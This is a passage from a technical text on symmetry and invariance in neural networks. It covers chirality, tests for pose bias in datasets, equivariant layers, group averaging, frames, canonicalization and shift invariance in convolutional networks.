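Often some of a group's transformations leave the labels unchanged but others don't, and the solution is to use a smaller group. For example, some molecules are chiral, meaning that they differ from their mirror images as a left hand differs from a right. The two forms have the same atoms, bonds and distances between atoms, but they can behave differently in the body. *GSF-χ* (Xie, Wang and Qiu, 2026) reports that one form of the drug thalidomide binds its target protein about ten times as strongly as the other.

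A model invariant to reflections as well as rotations makes the same prediction for an input and its mirror image. If the correct values are y and −y and the model predicts c for both, its average squared error is ((c − y)² + (c + y)²)/2 = c² + y², which is at least y². Making the model invariant only to rotations and translations removes this bound.

An architecture's name doesn't reliably show which symmetry group it uses. *Learning Molecular Chirality via Chiral Determinant Kernels* (2026) lists the SE(3)-Transformer, named after the group of rotations and translations, among the models that are sensitive to reflections. But *Chi-Geometry* (2025), a benchmark for chirality, classes the SE(3)-Transformer that it tested as reflection-invariant, and the model labelled left- and right-handed centres no better than chance. A simple network without that invariance also did no better than chance,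 so removing the wrong symmetry makes the task possible but doesn't ensure that the model learns it.

Sometimes the larger group is right and only the assumed action on the output is wrong. Electronic circular dichroism compares how strongly a molecule absorbs left- and right-circularly polarised light. Reflecting the molecule leaves the number and positions of the peaks in its spectrum unchanged but reverses their signs. *Parity-equivariant prediction of conformer-resolved electronic circular dichroism spectra accelerates absolute configuration assignment* (2026) therefore keeps reflections in the group and makes the output change sign under reflection. Data on one form of a molecule then determines the model's prediction for its mirror image. Xie and colleagues built a similar rule into their model, which slightly reduced accuracy when the training data covered both forms but helped when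 labelled mirror images were scarce.

Gravity reduces the group in a different way. Without gravity, rotating a whole physical scene in any direction gives another physically possible scene, but under gravity a stack of blocks tipped on its side collapses. *Learning Physical Dynamics with Subequivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2022) keeps only the rotations and reflections that leave the direction of gravity unchanged, which are rotations about the vertical axis and reflections in vertical planes. A model built this way is guaranteed to generalize to a robot that faces a new direction, but not to one on a slope. If the model also receives the direction of gravity as an input, and that direction rotates with the scene, the full group applies again.

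Engineers who do not know whether a preferred direction exists can train a model that allows for one. *Equivariant Sheaf Neural Networks* (Borgi, Severino and colleagues, 2026) adds a direction to the model, along with a learned coefficient that sets how strongly it matters. When the coefficient is zero, the model is exactly equivariant to all rotations, reflections and translations. At any other value, even a small one, the guarantee covers only the transformations that preserve the direction.

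Building in a symmetry group slightly larger than the task's own can still be better than building in none. In one set of simulations, Wang's world-model study broke the rotational symmetry of the true dynamics along a fixed axis, varying the size of the break and the amount of training data. The models were trained on a narrow range of orientations and tested on new data from all orientations. The fully equivariant model had the lower error in at least 24 of the 25 settings, although the theorem no longer guaranteed equal error.

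### Testing data for preferred poses

Whether transformed inputs occur is a question about inputs alone, so it needs no labels. The test by Lawrence and colleagues works as follows:

1. Split the training set at random into two halves, and do the same with the test set.
2. Apply a random transformation from the group to each input in one half of each set, and leave the other halves alone.
3. Discard the task's labels. Label the untouched inputs 0 and the transformed inputs 1.
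4. Train a small classifier on the training inputs to predict these new labels.
5. Measure its accuracy on the test inputs.

The more strongly the original data favours certain poses, the further the accuracy can rise above the 50% expected from guessing.

For a finite group, the best possible accuracy has a simple formula. Consider one orbit of r inputs, where the original data contains the i-th input with probability θ_i. After a random transformation, each input has probability 1/r. Half of the examples come from each source, so the i-th input arrives as an original with probability θ_i/2 and as a transformed example with probability 1/(2r). The best classifier guesses the likelier source and is wrong with the smaller of these two probabilities. Its accuracy is therefore

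1 − ½ × sum over i of min(1/r, θ_i).

For an orbit of four, such as the quarter-turns of one picture, this gives:

| Probabilities of the four poses in the data | Sum of the minima | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.55 | 72.5% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 87.5% |

Even in the last row the classifier can't reach 100%, because a quarter of the random turns are by 0 degrees and leave the picture unchanged. On MNIST the researchers measured about 87%, almost exactly the value for digits that always appear upright. Continuous 3D rotations don't have this limit, since a random rotation almost never leaves an object in its original pose.

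| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy of the pose test |
|---|---|---|
| QM9 | Small molecules | 98.3% |
| Revised MD17, aspirin | Snapshots from a simulation of one molecule | 97.9% |
| Revised MD17, ethanol | The same for another molecule | 79.8% |
| OC20 | Molecules on catalyst surfaces | 99.3% |
| OC20, molecules alone | The same without the surfaces | 96.5% |
| ModelNet40 | 3D shapes of everyday objects | 93.9% |

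Much of this bias comes from how people prepared the data. The software that generated QM9's molecular structures can align them by default, OC20's catalyst slabs all lie in the same plane, and the shapes in the common version of ModelNet40 are all aligned. The order of a dataset's elements can also be biased. In a collection of crystals written out as text for language models, a classifier distinguished the original atom order from a shuffled one 95% of the time, though the order has no physical meaning.

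Under continuous rotations, a classifier could also score close to 100% on data with two fixed poses, so a high score does not mean that each object has only one pose. A low score can mean that the classifier missed a pattern, as happened with the spirals, where spotting a shifted point was nearly as hard as the original task. Network size mattered little on QM9, where classifiers with 27,000 to 3.2 million parameters all scored between 98.0% and 98.7%.

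The score also describes only the dataset, not the poses that will occur in use. To compare the two, an engineer could train the same kind of classifier to distinguish training inputs from unlabelled inputs collected in use, though it would also detect differences unrelated to pose.

### Whether pose predicts the label

Preferred poses matter more if they contain information about the label. Lawrence and colleagues measure this separately. An untrained equivariant network assigns each input a pose, which is a member of the group, and a second network predicts the label from that pose alone. They repeat this with randomly rotated inputs, which removes any connection between pose and label. Their measure is the loss with random rotations divided by the loss without them. For accuracy they invert the ratio, so a value above 1 always means pose helps predict the label.

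On ModelNet40, pose alone gave 12.5% accuracy, against 8.9% after random rotation, a ratio of 1.41. For three properties of the molecules in QM9, the ratios were between 1.02 and 1.05, so the molecules' orientations, though strongly biased, barely helped predict those properties. As a check, the researchers took QM7b, another set of small molecules, and aligned each molecule's dipole moment (a vector that describes how its charge is distributed) with a fixed axis. The ratio for predicting the dipole rose from 1.03 to 3.54. An unconstrained model's error fell from 0.100 to 0.037, below the equivariant model's 0.041, which the alignment could not change.

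An equivariant network cannot use pose as a clue, even during training. The researchers prove that if the loss is invariant, rotating each training input together with its label, by a different arbitrary amount for each pair, leaves every step of gradient descent unchanged. Two equivariant networks with the same starting weights therefore end up identical if one is trained on aligned data and the other on the same data in random poses.

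The measured losses in accuracy mostly follow this pattern. On QM9, models with built-in or learned rotational symmetry matched or beat the unconstrained one for nearly all properties, even on the original, aligned test set, possibly because small groups of atoms occur at many angles even if whole molecules do not. The pose test scored only 65.9% on such fragments. On ModelNet40, an unconstrained network reached 78.14% on the original test set and an equivariant one 60.06%. The two networks had different architectures, but training the unconstrained network on randomly rotated shapes also lowered its accuracy, to 61.97%. Similar losses occur in image networks.

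### Why invariance can raise error on the original data

Discarding a predictive feature that changes under the group can raise the error even if the true labels are exactly invariant. Lawrence and colleagues prove this for linear regression, where the target is a weighted sum of invariant features plus noise. In biased data, the features that change under the group can be correlated with the invariant ones.

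For example, suppose the correct answer is an invariant feature a, and the group flips the sign of another feature b that nearly always equals a in the data. Noise in the training labels can then easily lead to a fit such as 5a − 4b, which is almost perfect on this data. Averaging the model's predictions over the group makes it exactly invariant, but this cancels b and leaves 5a, which is five times the correct answer.

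| Input | Correct answer | Unconstrained model, 5a − 4b | Averaged model, 5a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Transformed: a = 1, b = −1 | 1 | 9 | 5 |

The general result has the same form. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of features, d₀ the number of invariant features and σ² the variance of the noise. If n is larger than d + 1 and the fit has no regularisation, the expected errors on the original distribution are

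- σ²d/(n − d − 1) for the unconstrained fit,
- σ²d₀/(n − d₀ − 1) for a fit that uses only the invariant features,
- σ²T/(n − d − 1) for the unconstrained fit averaged over the group afterwards.

T equals d₀ if all poses are equally likely, and grows without limit as the correlation between invariant and other features strengthens. With 24 examples and three features, one of them invariant, the unconstrained fit has an error of 0.15σ² and a fit using only the invariant feature has an error of about 0.045σ². Averaging has an error of 0.05σ² if T is 1, but 0.5σ² if T is 10, which is more than three times the unconstrained error.

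In this regime, where there are fewer features than examples, the harm comes from imposing invariance after training. A fit restricted to invariant features, which here is equivalent to training on all transformed copies, always does better than the unconstrained fit. With more features than examples, as is common in neural networks, the invariant fit can do worse. The researchers studied a simplified case with many invariant features, some of them strongly correlated with features that are not invariant. If there are fewer of these correlated pairs than examples, both fits are correct on average in the limit of strong correlation, but the invariant fit varies more with the training sample and so has the larger error. A simulation with 100 examples and 500 features, 200 of them invariant, gave the same result. These results are for linear models, so they show that invariance can hurt on biased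 data but can't be used to predict how much it will hurt a particular network.

All of this is consistent with the orbit-error theorem, which compares one invariant model's error on an input with its error on the transformed copy. The regression result compares two different models on the original distribution. In the small example, the averaged model has an error of 4 on both inputs, as the theorem implies, while the unconstrained model has an error of 0 on one and 8 on the other.

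ModelNet40 shows the same trade-off. The unconstrained network's accuracy fell from 78.14% on aligned shapes to 16.91% on randomly rotated ones, while the equivariant network's stayed at 60.06%. If a fraction q of the shapes in use were randomly rotated and the rest were aligned, the unconstrained network's average accuracy would be 78.14 − 61.23q percent, so the equivariant network would be more accurate once q exceeded about 30%.

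## Building a model that is exactly invariant

Engineers who know a task's symmetry group can build an exactly invariant model in three main ways. They can tie the weights in each layer so that the layer commutes with the group, which requires a new architecture. The other two methods work with an existing network. Engineers can average the network's outputs over transformed copies of the input, or they can use canonicalization, which moves each input to one standard pose before the network processes it.

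### The commuting condition

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Let ρ(g) be the matrix by which g acts on the layer's input, and ρ′(g) the matrix by which it acts on the output. Equivariance requires Wρ(g)x = ρ′(g)Wx for every x. Two matrices that agree on every vector are equal, so

Wρ(g) = ρ′(g)W for every g in the group.

These are linear equations in the entries of W, so any weighted sum of solutions is also a solution. Engineers solve the equations once, and training then chooses only the coefficients of the sum. They don't have to check every member of the group, because a matrix that commutes with g and with h also commutes with gh.

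For groups that only rearrange entries, the solution given by Jegelka and Tahmasebi is that two weights W_ij and W_kl must be equal whenever some member of the group moves position i to k and j to l. On a ring of n positions, for example, shifts move the pair (1, 2) to (2, 3), then to (3, 4), and so on. W therefore has one free weight for each offset between positions, n in total instead of n², and the layer is a convolution that wraps around.

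The group convolution in Cohen and Welling's networks uses the same idea. Its output at a group element g is the sum of f(h)ψ(g⁻¹h) over all h in the group, where f is the feature map and ψ is the filter. With quarter-turns, each filter produces four feature maps instead of one, so memory and computation grow with the number of orientations.

If the group contains every permutation of n items, it can move any diagonal entry of W to any other diagonal position, and any off-diagonal entry to any other off-diagonal position. It never moves an entry from one kind of position to the other. Only two free weights remain, and

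W = λI + γ11ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is the matrix of ones. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved that a standard layer with one number per item is permutation equivariant only in this form. The layer multiplies each item by λ and adds γ times the total. With λ = 1 and γ = −1/3, it subtracts the mean from a three-item list, turning [5, 3, 4] into [1, −1, 0].

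### Sum pooling over a set

To get an invariant output from a set, a network can compute features φ of each item, add them up and pass the total to a further function r:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = r(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)).

Reordering the items changes only the order of the additions, so the total stays the same apart from rounding. The computation grows in proportion to n, although the permutation group has n! members.

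Take the list [5, 3, 4] and the features φ(x) = (x, x², x³). The total is

(5, 25, 125) + (3, 9, 27) + (4, 16, 64) = (12, 50, 216),

and all six orderings of the list give it. The function r could then compute the variance as 50/3 − (12/3)² = 2/3. The first feature alone would not be enough, because [4, 4, 4] also adds up to 12 but has a variance of 0.

These three totals preserve everything except the order. The sum of the products of pairs is (12² − 50)/2 = 47, and the product of all three numbers is (12³ − 3 × 12 × 50 + 2 × 216)/6 = 60. The numbers are therefore the solutions of t³ − 12t² + 47t − 60 = 0, which are 3, 4 and 5. Any invariant function of three numbers can thus be written in this form. *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019) gives the general result that, for continuous functions, p features are enough for sets of up to p numbers. With fewer features,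 the sum can be the same for sets that the model must distinguish.

In practice φ and r are both neural networks. Zaheer and colleagues trained such a model to add up the digits in sets of at most ten images, then tested it on sets of up to 50. With 50 images, it got the sum wrong about 40% of the time, roughly what a 1% error rate per digit would produce. The larger set size therefore added little error beyond that from misread digits. This task suits the architecture unusually well, because the correct answer is a sum.

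### Solving the condition for three-dimensional vectors

Networks for point clouds and molecules often use vectors as features, so that rotating the input rotates each feature. A linear map from C vectors to C′ vectors consists of one 3×3 block B for each pair of input and output vectors. The same rotation R acts on both, so each block must satisfy BR = RB for every rotation. Three rotations are enough to solve this:

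1. A half-turn about the z-axis reverses x and y but leaves z alone. Commuting with it forces every entry of B that mixes z with x or y to be zero.
2. A half-turn about the x-axis does the same for the entries that mix x with y or z, so B is diagonal.
3. A third of a turn about the line x = y = z moves each axis onto the next, so the three diagonal entries are equal.

B is therefore a number m times the identity, which commutes with every other rotation as well. The full weight matrix is

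W = M ⊗ I₃,

where M is an ordinary C′ by C matrix and the symbol ⊗ means that each entry of M multiplies its own copy of the 3×3 identity. Each output vector is a weighted sum of the input vectors, which engineers call channel mixing. The number of free weights falls from 9CC′ to CC′. Litany, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Neurons*, built point-cloud networks from this layer.

In two dimensions, the set of solutions is larger. Rotations of the plane commute with each other, so a block can be any combination aI + bJ, where J is a quarter-turn. Wang points out that channel mixing alone omits J. Channel mixing is still exactly equivariant in the plane, but it can't turn a vector by a fixed angle, which some tasks may require.

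### Which nonlinearities are allowed

If the group only rearranges a feature map's entries, applying the same function to each entry preserves equivariance. One such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. However, applying ReLU to the coordinates of a vector breaks rotation equivariance. ReLU leaves (1, 0, 0) unchanged, but a half-turn about the z-axis takes that vector to (−1, 0, 0), which ReLU turns into zero. Adding a fixed bias vector also breaks equivariance, because the bias does not rotate with the input.

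Litany and colleagues replace ReLU with a version for vectors. The layer uses channel mixing to compute a vector q and a direction k. If the inner product q·k is zero or positive, the output is q. Otherwise the layer removes the part of q that lies along k:

q − (q·k / ‖k‖²)k.

For example, if q = (1, −2, 0) and k = (0, 1, 0), the inner product is −2 and the output is (1, 0, 0). Rotating the input rotates q and k together and leaves their inner product unchanged, so the layer takes the same branch and its output rotates too. In general, a layer can multiply a vector by any function of lengths and inner products. Batch normalization rescales features using averages over many examples. It has to use the vectors' lengths because the examples may be in different poses.

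To produce an invariant output, the network can end with inner products between its vectors. Reflections also preserve inner products, so a network built only from these parts is invariant to reflections too. The determinant of three vectors changes sign under reflection, and Jegelka and Tahmasebi note that adding determinants makes the description specific to rotations.

When tied layers fail, the cause is usually a single component that violates the condition, such as a stray bias. Tied layers also require engineers to design the whole network around the symmetry group. *SAVLA* (2026), a paper on robot control, calls this impractical for a pretrained network with billions of parameters.

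### Why training cannot break tied weights

When a layer stores M and computes W = M ⊗ I₃, the optimizer can change only M. Every M gives a W that satisfies the commuting condition, so no training step can break the symmetry. The same is true of the vector version of ReLU, because q and k come from channel mixing.

A free matrix that starts with the symmetry can lose it during training. Noisy labels and a finite sample usually make the gradient slightly asymmetric, and each step can move the matrix further from the symmetry condition. Adam, a widely used optimizer, can add to this drift because it rescales each weight's step separately, which does not commute with rotation. Lau and Su (2026), in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, argue that the symmetry of the parameters should determine the optimizer's geometry.

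Wang tested how much the optimizer affects equivariance error. A point-cloud world model with tied weights had an error of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ after training with Muon and AdamW, 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ with Adam and 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not rescale weights separately. Errors this small come from limited numerical precision. An unconstrained model trained with Adam had an error of 0.665.

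In a second experiment, Wang fitted a linear map from two 3D vectors to two others. The true map satisfied the commuting condition, but the labels contained noise. The table gives the distance from the trained matrix to the nearest matrix that satisfies the condition.

| Parametrization | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Tied weights, M ⊗ I₃ | 0 | 0 |
| Free matrix that starts symmetric | 0.015 | 0.0052 |

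The zeros follow from the algebra, so they only confirm that the code is correct. The free matrix drifted with both optimizers, about 2.9 times as far with Adam as with SGD, which fits Lau and Su's concern about Adam. Tying the weights prevented the drift, which choosing SGD only reduced. The free matrix was only 6×6, so we can't use this experiment to predict how far a large network would drift.

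### Averaging over the group

Any network f becomes invariant to a finite group if its outputs are averaged over all the group's members:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) × sum over g of f(g⁻¹x).

The average is invariant because replacing x with hx only reorders its terms. Each term f(g⁻¹x) becomes f(g⁻¹hx), which equals f(k⁻¹x) with k = h⁻¹g, and as g runs through the group, k also takes every value exactly once. For an equivariant output, the model instead averages g f(g⁻¹x), where applying g to each prediction reverses the effect of applying g⁻¹ to the input.

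Averaging runs the network once for each member of the group, which means two runs for mirror images, four for quarter-turns and 3,628,800 for the permutations of ten items. It works well for small groups. In *When and How to Canonize*, Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026) found that averaging over quarter-turns raised a convolutional network's accuracy on randomly rotated digits from 94.7% to 97.3%.

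A network trained only on upright images may perform poorly inside such an average, because three of its four inputs would be in unfamiliar orientations. *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026) warns of this problem. Training the network as part of the average avoids it.

### Why a sample of a continuous group is not enough

The proof requires the transformation h to map the set of transformations used in the average onto itself. The set of all rotations has this property for every rotation h, but a finite sample has it only for some. Suppose a network's output is cos 8θ for an image at angle θ, and a model averages this output over eight turns spaced 45 degrees apart. Each turn adds a multiple of 360 degrees to 8θ, so all eight outputs are equal and averaging changes nothing. The average is exactly invariant to the eight turns, but rotating an image from 0 to 22.5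 degrees still changes the average from 1 to −1. Eight turns would be enough if the output varied with angle only at frequencies below 8, but an ordinary network has no such limit.

When a model averages over randomly chosen rotations, the error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rotations, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs. Drawing a new sample of rotations can also change the answer for the same image. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, average over several sampled transformations at test time and describe the resulting model as approximately invariant.

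Sampling can fail when a finite group is very large. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, turned handwritten digits into sets of 100 points in random order. An ordinary network classified 25.5% of them correctly. Training it on random reorderings and averaging over 25 of them at test time gave 22.6%, because 25 orderings are a negligible share of the roughly 10¹⁵⁸ possible.

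### Frames

Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021) showed in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* that averaging a network's outputs over a small subset of the group can give exact invariance if the subset transforms with the input. They call this subset a frame, F(x), and require F(gx) = gF(x). Every member of F(gx) then has the form gh, with h in F(x), so the network receives (gh)⁻¹gx = h⁻¹x. These are the same inputs it receives for x, so its average output is the same.

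One method for 3D point clouds centres the cloud and finds its principal axes, the perpendicular directions that describe how its points spread out. The axes turn with the cloud, but each can point either way, which gives eight combinations. Four of these are rotations without a reflection, so running the network once for each of the four and averaging the outputs makes the model exactly invariant to infinitely many rotations.

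The method fails when the cloud spreads equally along two axes, as the corners of a cube do, because infinitely many pairs of axes then fit equally well. Symmetric inputs also need larger frames. If s leaves x unchanged, then F(x) = F(sx) = sF(x), so the frame must contain sh whenever it contains h, and it has at least as many members as there are transformations that leave x unchanged. *Equivariance via Minimal Frame Averaging for More Symmetries and Efficiency* (2024) gives the example of a graph in which every pair of nodes is connected, which all permutations leave unchanged. For an invariant output, h and sh give the model the same input, so one run for each distinct input is enough, provided the program can identify the duplicates with little computation.

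### Canonicalization and orbit mappings

A canonicalization c maps every member of an orbit to the same member of that orbit. Since c(gx) = c(x), the model f(c(x)) is exactly invariant for any network f. It needs only one run of the network, plus the computation to find the standard pose c(x).

For an equivariant output, the canonicalizer must also return the transformation h(x) that relates the input to the standard pose. *CP²* (2025) describes the learned version, in which a small network predicts h(x). The complete model is

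h(x) f(h(x)⁻¹x).

This works if h(gx) = g h(x), because then h(gx)⁻¹gx = h(x)⁻¹x, so the main network receives the same input and the final output turns by g. An ordinary network that only estimates the pose does not satisfy this condition exactly, so it provides no guarantee, and *SAVLA* notes that errors in the estimated pose carry over directly to the prediction. The standard pose should also be one that appears in the main network's training data, so *CP²* adds a training term that pulls the predicted poses towards those in the original data.

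In *Training or Architecture?* (2021), Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues define an orbit mapping as a rule that selects one member of each orbit. One such rule chooses the member with the highest value of some score. For a list of three positive numbers, the score could be the first entry plus half the second plus a third of the third. Maximising this score sorts the list from largest to smallest. Among the orderings of [5, 3, 4], for example, [5, 4, 3] has the highest score, 5 + 4/2 + 3/3 = 8. The score can also be a trained network, provided the program always finds the maximum and only one member of the orbit attains it.

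One method for images rotates each picture until its average brightness gradient points upwards. It was tested with classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs at every whole degree of rotation.

| Model | Original images | Average over rotations | Worst rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.98% | 40.06% | 1.31% |
| Training on rotated copies | 85.54% | 75.99% | 44.71% |
| Orbit mapping in training and use | 87.99% | 84.12% | 68.60% |

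The orbit mapping improved accuracy most at the worst rotation. Accuracy still varied with the angle because rotating a pixel image requires interpolation, so the result is not an exact member of the original's orbit. If the average gradient is zero, as for a centred ring, every rotation has the same score and the rule needs a second criterion to choose one.

### Ties and discontinuity

Some ties are harmless. When a program sorts [5, 3, 3], either 3 can come first because the sorted list is the same. But ties can cause trouble when each item has several coordinates. Jegelka and Tahmasebi give an example with three points, sorted by their first coordinate and then, if those are equal, by their second:

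| Input points | Sorted points |
|---|---|
| (5, 1), (3, 7), (3, 8) | (3, 7), (3, 8), (5, 1) |
| (5, 1), (3.01, 7), (3, 8) | (3, 8), (3.01, 7), (5, 1) |

Changing one coordinate by 0.01 swaps the order of two points, so the network's inputs change by about 1 in two places. The model is still exactly invariant to reordering, but it is discontinuous, so a tiny measurement error can change its prediction abruptly.

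A better sorting rule can't remove every jump. For example, the two ends of a rod centred at the origin form an unordered pair of points, and a canonicalization has to list one end first. If the canonical form changes continuously as the rod slowly rotates by half a turn, the same end must stay first throughout, since switching ends would be a jump. But after the half-turn the ends have swapped places, so the set of points is the same as at the start. The canonical form must then be the same too, which puts the other end first. This is a contradiction, so no continuous canonicalization exists.

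Dym and colleagues used algebraic topology to determine when several common groups have a continuous canonicalization. In the rows on rotation, the points have a fixed order and the rotations are about the origin.

| Group | Input | Does a continuous canonicalization exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Translations | Points in any dimension | Yes, for example by moving the first point to the origin |
| Permutations | A list of numbers | Yes, by sorting |
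| Permutations | Two or more points in two or more dimensions | No |
| Rotations | n points in d dimensions, d at least 2 | Only if n is less than d |
| Rotations and reflections | n points in d dimensions | Only if n is at most d |

A 3D cloud of three or more points therefore has no continuous canonicalization under rotation. Small frames don't guarantee continuity either. For permutations of points in two or more dimensions, Dym and colleagues prove that the only frame that always preserves continuity is the entire group. For rotations of two or more points in the plane, no finite frame always preserves it.

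Their solution is to weight the members of the frame differently. In the plane, the model rotates the cloud once for each point, to put that point on the positive horizontal axis, and takes a weighted average of the network's outputs. A point's weight falls to zero before the point reaches the centre, where its direction becomes undefined. For n points, this takes at most n runs of the network. A similar construction in three dimensions takes at most n(n − 1) runs, or 380 for 20 points.

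Sorting the points by horizontal position gave 85.6% accuracy on the 100-point digits. Two weighted frames for permutations gave 88.4% and 88.7% with 25 sampled orderings at test time, but about 75% with a single ordering. The researchers sampled these frames instead of computing them in full, so the higher accuracies came from models that were only approximately invariant.

*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) avoids the discontinuity by letting the standard pose depend on the prediction network. For example, a model can try every rotation of the input and return the highest score from a continuous network. As the input changes, the best rotation may jump from one angle to another, but only where the two scores are equal, so the returned score does not jump.

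### How often canonicalization fails in practice

Near-ties matter in practice because molecules are often symmetric. In *LexiCan*, Sanchez, Mihajlovic and colleagues (2026) rotated 188,249 symmetric molecules at random and compared the canonical forms before and after. They counted a failure when the two differed by more than 0.1 ångström, about a tenth of the length of a typical bond to hydrogen. Principal axes without a rule for choosing their directions failed on 99.9% of molecules. The implementation of ASUN, an earlier method that is exact in theory, failed on 43.8%.

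Their own method, LexiCan, had no failures. It places the atom farthest from the centre on the vertical axis, then reads the other atoms in order around that axis, starting from the position that comes first in a fixed ordering. If several atoms are equally far from the centre, it tries each one and keeps the result that comes first in the ordering. It also treats distances as equal if they differ by less than a set tolerance. A larger tolerance takes more time and can make different poses give different results, while a smaller one makes the method more sensitive to small changes.

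The impossibility result applies to LexiCan. Shifts of size 10⁻⁸ caused no jumps in 64,000 trials, but shifts of size 0.01 caused jumps in 52% of trials. When the researchers gradually twisted a hydrogen peroxide molecule through a symmetric shape, LexiCan jumped 24 times, compared with only 3 for principal axes.

Discontinuity can also make learning harder, because nearly identical objects may reach the network in very different forms. Sverdlov and colleagues prove that their upper bound on a canonicalized model's generalization error lies between the bounds for an invariant model and an unconstrained one. Such bounds can be loose, but accuracy on ModelNet40 followed the same order. A simple network scored 44.1% without canonicalization, 69.2% with points sorted by coordinate, and 74.2% with points sorted along a Hilbert curve, which tends to keep neighbouring points close in the order.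 An invariant sum-pooling network scored 75.5%.

### Choosing a construction

Engineers can also combine constructions. A point-cloud model can subtract the mean position to remove translations, use tied layers to handle rotations, and end with sum pooling over the points. Puny and colleagues prove that a frame can add rotation invariance to a permutation-invariant network if the frame does not depend on the order of the points.

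| Construction | When to use it | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied layers | A new model for a group with known equivariant layers, such as permutations or 3D rotations | A redesign of every layer, and more feature maps for group convolutions | One component breaks the symmetry, or the layers cannot represent the task |
| Full averaging | An existing network and a small finite group, such as mirror images or quarter-turns | One run per member of the group | Sampling a large or continuous group gives only approximate invariance |
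| Frame | Rotations of inputs with clear axes and few symmetries | Four runs for 3D rotations with principal axes | The axes become ambiguous and the output can jump |
| Weighted frame | Small point clouds for which continuity matters | Up to n(n − 1) runs for n points under 3D rotation | Large clouds force sampling, which loses exactness |
| Canonicalization | A large pretrained network, or a group with a continuous standard form, such as translations | One run, plus finding the pose | The output jumps near ties, or a learned pose estimate is inexact |

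## Keeping translation invariance on pixel grids

Convolutional networks without subsampling can be exactly invariant to shifts, but most networks in use subsample because smaller feature maps save memory and computation and let later filters cover more of the image. Subsampling breaks the invariance, and researchers have spent several years trying to restore it without giving up the savings.

### What a one-pixel shift does

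Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives the example of the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, which wraps around at the ends. Max pooling with a window and stride of two keeps the larger value of each pair, giving 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal shifts by one place, the pairs change and the same layer gives 1, 1, 1, 1. Neither output is a shifted copy of the other. Their totals are 2 and 4, so summing the output values does not restore invariance.

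Max pooling first takes the maximum over a window that slides one place at a time, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. This step is shift equivariant. The layer then keeps only the values at even positions, counting from zero. After a one-pixel shift of the input, those positions hold the values that were at odd positions, so the layer keeps a different set of values. The loss of shift equivariance comes entirely from this subsampling.

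Let S be the sum of all the values before subsampling, and let A be the alternating sum x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − x₃ and so on. Then

total of the even positions = (S + A)/2, and total of the odd positions = (S − A)/2.

In the example, S = 6 and A = −2, which gives totals of 2 and 4. Shifting by one pixel preserves the total only if A is zero.

Shifting the input by a multiple of the stride is harmless, because the layer keeps the same values and only their positions change. But the strides of successive layers multiply. Azulay and Weiss put the combined factor at 60 for InceptionResNetV2, a large image classifier, so they expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found the same periodic pattern in networks that average their feature maps at the end. Accuracy peaked when the shift matched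 the pooling stride and dropped in between.

### The sampling theorem

Fast waves sampled too coarsely look the same as slow ones. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wheels in films appear to turn backwards. If a layer keeps every second value of +1, −1, +1, −1, the result is a constant +1, or a constant −1 if the input shifts by one pixel.

According to the sampling theorem, regular samples determine a signal exactly if the sampling rate is more than twice the signal's highest frequency. Downsampling with a stride of s therefore avoids aliasing if every wave in the feature map takes more than 2s pixels to repeat, or more than four pixels for a stride of two.

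Azulay and Weiss use the theorem to prove that pooling can be invariant even after subsampling. Let r(x) be the feature map at position x, and let xᵢ be the positions that the layer keeps. If the map meets the condition, a fixed interpolation rule B recovers every value from the kept ones:

r(x) = sum over i of B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ).

Adding up both sides over all positions x gives

sum over x of r(x) = sum over i of r(xᵢ) × [sum over x of B(x − xᵢ)] = K × sum over i of r(xᵢ).

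K is the same for every kept position because moving B along the grid does not change its total. The left side is the total of the full feature map. A shift does not change that total, so the total of the kept values also stays the same, although the individual values can change.

Suppose a feature detector responds only when an eye is exactly at the centre of its window. With a stride of two, it detects an eye on an even pixel but misses one on an odd pixel. A detector with a broader response gives weaker signals at several neighbouring positions, and the sum of these signals can stay constant as the eye moves.

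### The one-pixel experiments

Azulay and Weiss measured the problem in six pretrained networks, using 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They made pairs of nearly identical images in four ways:

1. Cut a random square out of the photograph, resize it, and then move the square diagonally by one pixel.
2. Shrink the photograph, place it on a black background, and move it by one pixel.
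3. Do the same, but fill in the background from neighbouring pixels.
4. Leave the small photograph in place and enlarge it by one pixel.

People cannot see the difference within a pair, but the networks changed their top prediction in up to about 30% of cases. The table gives the share of changed predictions for five of the networks under the first two protocols. Keras and PyTorch are software packages that supply their own trained copies of each architecture.

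| Network | Moved crop | Small image on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Keras | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16, PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet50, Keras | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet50, PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet121, PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

The researchers did not search for the most harmful shift, as an attacker would. They applied one fixed shift and counted the changes.

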